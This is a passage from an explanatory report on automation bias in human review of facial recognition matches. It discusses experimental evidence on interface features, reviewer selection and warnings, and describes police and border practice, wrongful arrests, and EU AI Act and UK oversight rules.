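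With a "cannot decide" option, reviewers can reject fewer true matches than under a stricter standard, while the matches they accept are just as reliable. In the same model, suppose a reviewer answers "match" at a similarity of 1.5 or more, "no match" below 0.5, and "cannot decide" in between. With equal numbers of true and false matches, 91% of accepted matches are true, the same as for a stricter reviewer who answers "match" at 1.5 or more and "no match" otherwise. But the stricter reviewer rejects 31% of true matches, while the one with the third answer rejects 7% and leaves 24% undecided. Sensitivity is the same for both, and someone else has to review the undecided cases, about a quarter of all pairs.

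An option to decline helps only if reviewers notice when they can't decide, and with poor images they often don't. In Merino and colleagues' test, average confidence was still about 70% on pictures so small that people did worse than guessing. An agency should therefore set a minimum image quality in the software instead of relying on reviewers to decline. It would have to test to find that minimum, because researchers had not established a resolution below which human face matching becomes unreliable.

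### Choosing and training reviewers

The specialist examiners in White and colleagues' passport experiment are the clearest example of reviewers who are better at telling matching faces from non-matching ones. Job experience doesn't reliably predict this ability. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which notaries and supermarket cashiers were no better than untrained people. An exception they cite is a 2017 study by Wirth and Carbon, in which German passport officers outperformed novices. Officers with more years in the job did worse, so their initial training may have helped at first and then worn off.

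Testing people directly seems a more promising way to choose reviewers. Among the 56 people who saw verdicts in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, accuracy without the machine correlated strongly with accuracy with it (0.86). People's estimates of their own accuracy correlated only weakly with their actual scores (0.34), so asking for volunteers who think they are good at faces would be a poor way to recruit. A questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict performance. The algorithm was always right, so the experiment could not test whether skilled people are better at catching its mistakes, though they probably are.

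The main drawback of relying on specialist examiners is that they are scarce. The Australian office in White and colleagues' study supplied only seven, so most agencies would have to save them for difficult matches.

### Prompts and delays

The evidence for the remaining features comes mostly from other tasks. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts a quick, habitual answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, but it missed the most important ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

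Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a forcing step, which required them to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing the suggestion and explanation. The rest had no AI.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
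| AI right (calculated from the other two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than people without AI. The steps also lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

By a rough calculation, the forcing steps made people somewhat more selective about when to follow the AI. If they had gained 19 points on the AI's errors simply by ignoring it more often, they would have had to act like the group without AI on about 46% of meals. Their accuracy when the AI was right would then have fallen to about 57%, well below the 67% they achieved. But these errors were easy to check because anyone could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, whereas a false match between two lookalikes has no such obvious sign of error.

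The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, and participants found them more complex than getting a suggestion immediately. The steps seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for people who don't. Only those who enjoy mental effort improved significantly at choosing both the right removal and the right replacement.

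Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can add mental load and make people perform worse.

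These features take time, a drawback suggested by the title of *If I Had All the Time in the World*, a 2023 study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against bias. A 30-second wait on each of the 60 lists that Australian passport staff checked daily would add half an hour to the day's work. With a live alert, the person might be gone before the wait ends. An interviewee in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such steps better than consumers, who tend to abandon systems that demand effort.

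### Written reasons and explanations

One forcing step suited to faces would be to have the reviewer fill in a form comparing ears, hairline, nose and scars one at a time. This might reveal a difference the reviewer had missed because the faces looked alike overall. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, having to give reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestion has reduced overreliance in other tasks, but that does not show how it would affect face matching.

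The agency should probably ask for reasons with both answers. If only "match" requires a written reason, reviewers can save work by rejecting. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment also favored the easier answer, rejecting fewer figures when they had to type a correction. The form also needs a "not visible" box, or reviewers may describe features, such as ears, that are too blurred to see.

An interface can explain the machine's suggestions. It might highlight the parts of two faces that contributed most to the score, so that a reviewer could notice if the machine had relied on a shadow or a pair of glasses. Yet Buçinca and colleagues' participants saw an explanation with every immediate suggestion and still accepted most of the wrong suggestions. The study had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so the researchers could not measure the explanations' effect. Vicente and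 Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Highlighting facial features is therefore unlikely to reduce overreliance, because a reviewer checking whether two highlighted noses match still has to compare the noses, which is the original task. Highlighting could still draw attention to a small mole, but it could equally draw attention away from a difference elsewhere.

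### Known false matches in the queue

An agency can mix pairs it knows to be false matches into real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This measures reviewers' accuracy, which ordinary casework rarely does, and exposes them to false matches more often.

The second effect is a change of criterion. The reviewer in the earlier example, who minimises errors when a tenth of the pairs are false matches, accepts 68% of the false matches and 98% of the true ones. Adding 20 planted false matches to every 100 pairs raises the share of false matches to a quarter. If the reviewer adapts fully, acceptance falls to 43% of the false matches and 93% of the true ones. Among the original 100 pairs, the reviewer then accepts two or three fewer false matches and rejects about five more true ones. The planted pairs also add 20% more comparisons.

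Feedback might also help reviewers tell correct machine outputs from errors, but the evidence is limited. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated alarm and fault-diagnosis system. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later caught more of the problems that the system failed to report, but was no less likely to follow wrong diagnoses.

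Accepting a false match is more like following a wrong diagnosis than failing to notice that a machine missed an alarm. Practice with searches that failed to return the right person may therefore do little to help reviewers reject the wrong one. The planted cases should be convincing lookalikes, and the agency must remove them before anyone acts on them. Where false matches are rare, feedback on real cases alone could make reviewers worse at catching them, because reviewers would keep learning that "match" was right.

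### Limits on pace and workload

More time should improve reviewers' own comparisons, so limiting how fast they work is one of the few measures that could raise sensitivity. Whether it would also make them defer less to the machine's wrong verdicts is unclear, because Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment was too small to settle the question.

Having too little to do can also be a problem. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people missed rare targets more often the longer they watched for them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander. This suggests giving reviewers short shifts and rotating them between tasks, as well as capping the number of cases per hour. These measures all take staff time, and the face studies above did not test how long a shift should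 be.

### Why a warning is a weak remedy

Telling reviewers about automation bias takes less work than any of these measures. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with a fictitious medical task, in which people judged whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample.

In the first experiment, people who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of those samples. The rate was 20% for people who had read that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 29% for people who had read neither. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered the error rate from about 30% to 17%. But in a repeat of that test with new participants, the rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it. People who worked without AI made few errors or none.

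Warned participants did not do noticeably worse when the AI was right, so the warning did not create a harmful general distrust. That may be because the correct answers were easy to see. When faces are difficult, a suspicious reviewer can't confirm a true match as easily. In the third experiment, the warning also helped after the AI was switched off. Unwarned people still repeated some of the AI's mistakes, while warned people did not differ significantly from those who had never used it.

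Training in how AI works may not be enough either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes an experiment in which physicians with such training could consult ChatGPT on six cases and were free to ignore it. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions. Trained physicians were therefore still vulnerable to AI errors, but this second-hand account includes no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

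Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that providers will treat this as a duty to include a notice. A notice does not remove many causes of the bias, such as tiredness, workload and a badly designed screen. The provider controls the screen, but tiredness and workload also depend on the shifts set by the agency using the system. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that such measures can go too far and make people discount correct answers.

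*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) similarly argues that forensic mental health experts need structured procedures because awareness of their own biases is not enough. Reviewers who are warned about bias must still correct for an influence they may not notice, whereas hiding the machine's verdict removes that influence.

The table lists the features with evidence from faces or fingerprints first, followed by those that rest mainly on other tasks.

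| Feature | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score instead of verdict | Less leaning towards "match"; sensitivity unchanged | A high score can make faces seem more alike | Moderate: a direct face experiment, but the algorithm made no errors |
| Hidden or shuffled ranks | More even attention; effect on errors unclear | Reviewers lose a clue to the likeliest candidate | Weak: mixed fingerprint results |
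| "None of these" | Allows a correct rejection, but many people still pick a face | Some true matches rejected | Weak: size of effect unknown |
| "Cannot decide" | Fewer wrong answers; sensitivity unchanged | More cases for a second reviewer | Weak: mostly a model |
| Selecting skilled reviewers | Better discrimination | Testing; few suitable people | Strong for face matching, weaker for catching machine errors |
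| Limits on pace | Probably better discrimination | More staff time | Weak: small face experiment on viewing time |
| Prompts and delays | More machine errors caught, some correct advice lost | Time and annoyance | Moderate in other tasks, with a failed test in psychiatry |
| Feature checks and written reasons | May reveal differences; can shift the criterion if only one answer needs a reason | Time | Weak: other tasks only |
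| Explanations | Little benefit unless they make checking easier | Can increase acceptance of wrong answers | Fairly strong in other tasks |
| Planted false matches with feedback | Stricter criterion; better discrimination unproven | Extra comparisons, more true matches rejected | Weak: model and a small process-control study |
| Warnings about AI error | From a clear reduction in errors to almost none | Cheap, but may cause general distrust | Moderate in other tasks, with inconsistent results |

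## What do police and border agencies ask reviewers to do, and what goes wrong?

Official guidance says little about most of these features. It mainly sets out who must check a match and what they may do once they accept it. Both the instructions and the mistakes that reviewers miss differ between live alerts, searches after an event and automated border gates.

### The review step in practice

Western Australia's police tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked van. Under the procedure described in Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, when a passer-by's face scores above the threshold against someone on the alert list, officers consider how similar the two images are, the similarity score, and "environmental and technical factors". They may then approach the person to confirm who it is. An alert alone is not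 grounds for arrest. This is a confirm design, but officers can also ask the person for a name and proof of identity, a step the laboratory experiments lacked.

A retrospective search in England and Wales involves both choosing among several possible matches and confirming one. According to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*, investigators send a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera to an operator trained to use the software. The operator searches the Police National Database (PND), which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar images. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains that the operator assesses these images by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it for accuracy and considers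 the other evidence.

The second check is not blind, because the investigating officer knows that both the software and a trained colleague have accepted the match. The first reviewer is not always a specialist, either. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, told a parliamentary committee that the Metropolitan Police had restricted searches to small expert teams when it introduced them in 2008. In 2013, all users of the national database gained access to searches. This wider access may have weakened the first check, since specialist examiners in White and colleagues' passport experiment picked far fewer wrong faces than ordinary passport officers did.

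Officials search the passport and immigration databases as well as custody photographs. In August, the Home Office (2026) issued guidance to its staff on requests from its own teams for passport and immigration searches.

At an automated border gate, an officer usually reviews only the travellers whom the gate turns away. The gate opens by itself if the software finds a match and no other check raises a problem. Most of the travellers turned away are presumably honest people with an old or poor photograph. An impostor whom the software accepts gets through unless an officer watching the gates steps in, so for false matches the gate is at best a veto design.

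### How often is a live alert wrong?

During the trial, Western Australia's cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The police give the error rate as 0.00065%, calculated as a share of all scanned faces. Reviewers see only the alerts, and 3.1% of those were wrong.

The police made 100 deployments and had about one false alert for every 11. If false alerts came at random, an officer who worked on ten deployments had about a 40% chance of never seeing one. False alerts were more common at the start. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* gives two incorrect alerts out of 33 for the first week, and Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives eight out of 209 for the first three months. Only one of the last 83 alerts was wrong, but these numbers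 are too small to establish that the system improved.

False alerts were rarer still in London. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so about one in 208 was false.

The earlier example of a live camera, which raised 30 false alerts for every five true ones, assumed a false positive rate of 0.3%, about 460 times the rate in Western Australia. Reviewers of real police alerts are therefore more like passport officers, who risk getting used to saying yes.

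If reviewers as good at matching faces as the Sydney passport officers, and as strict, had judged the 292 alerts from the pictures alone, they would have rejected about eight of the nine false alerts but also 17 of the 283 true ones. If equally skilled reviewers had set their strictness to make as few errors as possible, they would have rejected only about one true alert but accepted four or five false ones.

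Police in Western Australia seem to have caught the nine errors by talking to the people flagged. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes the police commissioner, Col Blanch, who said that each incorrect alert had led officers to talk to the person and ask questions, and that none had led to an arrest. If so, officers approached all nine people, and comparing the pictures did not prevent this. Officers may have dismissed other alerts on screen without counting them as incorrect. Asking people who they are is a much better test than looking at their face again, but it still means that police stop an innocent person.

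Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia disputed the error rate, arguing that it should depend on how many of the 122 people arrested are eventually convicted. But convictions don't measure whether the software identified people correctly, since a court can acquit someone who was correctly identified. A more serious problem is that the published results don't include how many people on the list walked past without triggering an alert.

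A small trial at a British port produced almost nothing to review. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes eight deployments at Holyhead in November 2025, in which cameras scanned about 7,500 faces. The deployments led to two interventions and no incorrect alerts. The organisers had aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, which would have meant seven or eight false alerts.

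### Searches that mostly find nobody

Reviewers can face the opposite situation in searches made after the event. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, and 193 of a separate database of child abuse images. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* reports that only 2% of these searches, about 80 in all, produced a potential match.

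Scottish operators would have reported many more potential matches if they had picked somebody from lists that didn't include the target as often as White and colleagues' participants did. The operators were probably much stricter, as one would expect of people who rarely see a match, although their lists may also have contained less convincing lookalikes.

We cannot tell from the 2% figure whether that strictness was justified, because the force did not record how accurate its matches were or how many led to an arrest or a solved case. A software fault had also made many custody photographs too small to search, so some people in the probe images could not have appeared on any list. South Wales Police had a much higher rate of 73% in the evaluation described earlier, but that rate excluded pictures the software had rejected for poor quality, and the two forces may have counted potential matches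 differently.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a review of retrospective facial recognition. The inspectorate's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises the review's findings and 16 recommendations. Inspectors considered the technology valuable when officers use it properly, but found that policies, training and supervision differed widely between forces.

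Much of the risk arose after the search. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports the inspectors' finding that experienced investigators generally knew they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so matches tend to reach the officers least prepared to question them.

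The Home Office published a survey of 779 database users at the same time. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users responded, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not. Respondents also had access to the database. HMICFRS found that most of the available training was for such operators, so the investigators who receive the results may know even less.

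Police in the UK request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Even a full audit would miss most wrong matches unless the auditor found out how each case ended.

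Data protection audits point to similar problems. *Facial recognition in policing*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), reports that five police forces it audited generally had a documented lawful basis for using the technology but still needed significant improvements.

### Where the check failed in three arrests

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, lists Alvi Choudhury's arrest in England among wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition, and says police held him for nine hours. The police said officers had visually assessed the match themselves, so the arrest is hard to blame on the lack of a human check.

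Such an assessment repeats the software's comparison, so a close likeness can cause errors in both. The public account does not show whether the officers deferred to the software or would have made the same mistake without it.

In the Robert Williams case, after the analyst chose Williams's expired licence photograph, Detroit detectives put it in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the CCTV footage. The police treated her choice as a witness identification, although it was another comparison between Williams and the same video.

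Jalil Richardson's wrongful arrest also followed a search and then a photo lineup. In cases like these, police can truthfully say they did not rely on the software alone, because somebody else picked the same person. How much that second identification adds to the evidence depends on why the suspect was in the lineup.

### Why a witness may only repeat the machine's mistake

Police might suspect a man of a robbery because they found the stolen phone in his flat. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the robber, so a witness who picks him from a fair lineup provides new information. But if they suspect him because software searched millions of photographs for the face most like the robber's, he is likely to resemble the robber even if he is innocent. A witness who remembers the robber well may then pick him for the same reason the software did.

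The lineups in Smith and colleagues' eyewitness study led to 68% correct identifications of guilty suspects and 10% false identifications of innocent ones. If half of all suspects are guilty, 87% of identified suspects are the right person:

0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.10) ≈ 87%

Suppose instead that every suspect comes from a face search, and that witnesses pick the innocent ones half the time because they look much more like the robber than the fillers do. With the same share of guilty suspects, the figure drops to

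0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.50) ≈ 58%

The 50% is an assumption, and the real rate would depend on the suspect, the fillers and the witness's memory. But the calculation shows how a lineup that works well for ordinary suspects could add very little after a search. Fillers who resemble the robber as closely as the suspect does would help, if police could find them.

Detectives can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose the software scores two faces as similar, an operator agrees, an officer agrees, and a witness picks the suspect. All four judgments rest on his appearance, so they aren't four independent reasons to arrest him. Independent evidence would come from something else, such as his phone's location, a fingerprint or a payment record. It could also clear him, for instance by placing him at work during the crime.

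### What the rules require

Under Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams, police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They may hold such a lineup only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires officer training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

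Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from *remote biometric identification* before anyone acts on it. The term covers both live alerts and retrospective searches. Each reviewer must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where agencies do most of their face searches. The rule does not apply to border gates that only check whether travellers match their own passports.

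The Act also leaves open how separate the two checks must be. Under its introductory text, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. The Act does not require the agency to hide the first person's answer from the second. An agency might therefore comply by having two people look at the same top-ranked face, one after the other, with the first person's "yes" still on the screen.

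Article 26 adds that police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a retrospective search. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because an officer who looks at the two faces and agrees with the software can argue that the decision no longer rests on the output alone. The Detroit settlement is stricter because it states that a lineup, a common form of apparent confirmation, is not enough.

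The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for people who compare faces at work, distinguishes three kinds of comparison. An *assessment* is quick, such as a check at a border. A *review* produces investigative leads, and a formal *examination* can support evidence in court. FISWG has also drafted guidance specifically on investigative leads. The distinction should discourage detectives from treating an operator's pick as the result of an examiner's full comparison.

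These rules and procedures have much more to say about people than about screens:

| Rule or procedure | What people must do | What it says about the interface |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people confirm a remote match, unless an exception applies | The provider must supply suitable interface tools, but can choose the layout |
| Detroit settlement | Police find independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest | It controls what follows a search, not how the analyst sees the results |
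| Western Australia's live alerts | Officers check each alert before acting | Officers consider both images and the score |
| UK retrospective searches | A trained operator checks the results, then an investigator does | The operator works from a list of similar faces |

Article 14 comes closest to regulating the interface. It requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. But a single match, a ranked list and a shuffled list could each meet that requirement. The Act does not specify how many candidates to show, whether to display scores, or whether reviewers should record an answer before they see the machine's answer.

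The UK government plans its own law. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a new regulator that could pause deployments, a code of practice, and a requirement that forces show independent test results on bias. HMICFRS wants the Home Office to set up a national facial recognition system with mandatory training by December 2027.

### Misuse, or a safeguard that does not work?

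Police chiefs respond that the technology is safe if officers follow the rules. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the national database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told LBC that retrospective facial recognition provides "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must check further. In this view, wrongful arrests happen because officers misuse leads, and the remedy is better training and supervision.

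The inspection partly supports her, since some officers had acted without corroborating a match. So does what happened in Western Australia, where officers found out in time that they had stopped the wrong people. But in the Choudhury and Williams cases, people did make a further check, which failed because it tested the same resemblance again. Training officers to "check the match" will not prevent this unless it also teaches them which checks are independent of that resemblance.

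In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the reviewer.

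The history of the UK's national database fits part of his argument. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's Cognitec algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. LBC reported concern that people from ethnic minorities, women and people in their twenties were more likely to appear in search results. Police chiefs raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches, but lowered it again within the month after police complained about the effect on their work. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, officials cite manual safeguards as the protection against the algorithm's bias.

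A lower threshold would be reasonable if reviewers reliably rejected the extra false matches, because police would find more offenders at little risk to anyone else. But forces did not keep the records needed to check whether reviewers did so, and HMICFRS could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The decision therefore relied on human review as a safeguard when nobody had measured how well it worked, the situation Green warns about.

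Agencies can accept his argument and still keep the reviewer, since a search with no human check would send every top-ranked lookalike straight to an investigator. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then show that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. For a face search, the agency would test operators on lists from its own software, some with the right person and some without, before relying on them to catch the software's errors. The bias tests in the UK government's plan examine only the technology, so a force could pass them without learning how often its operators pick the wrong face.
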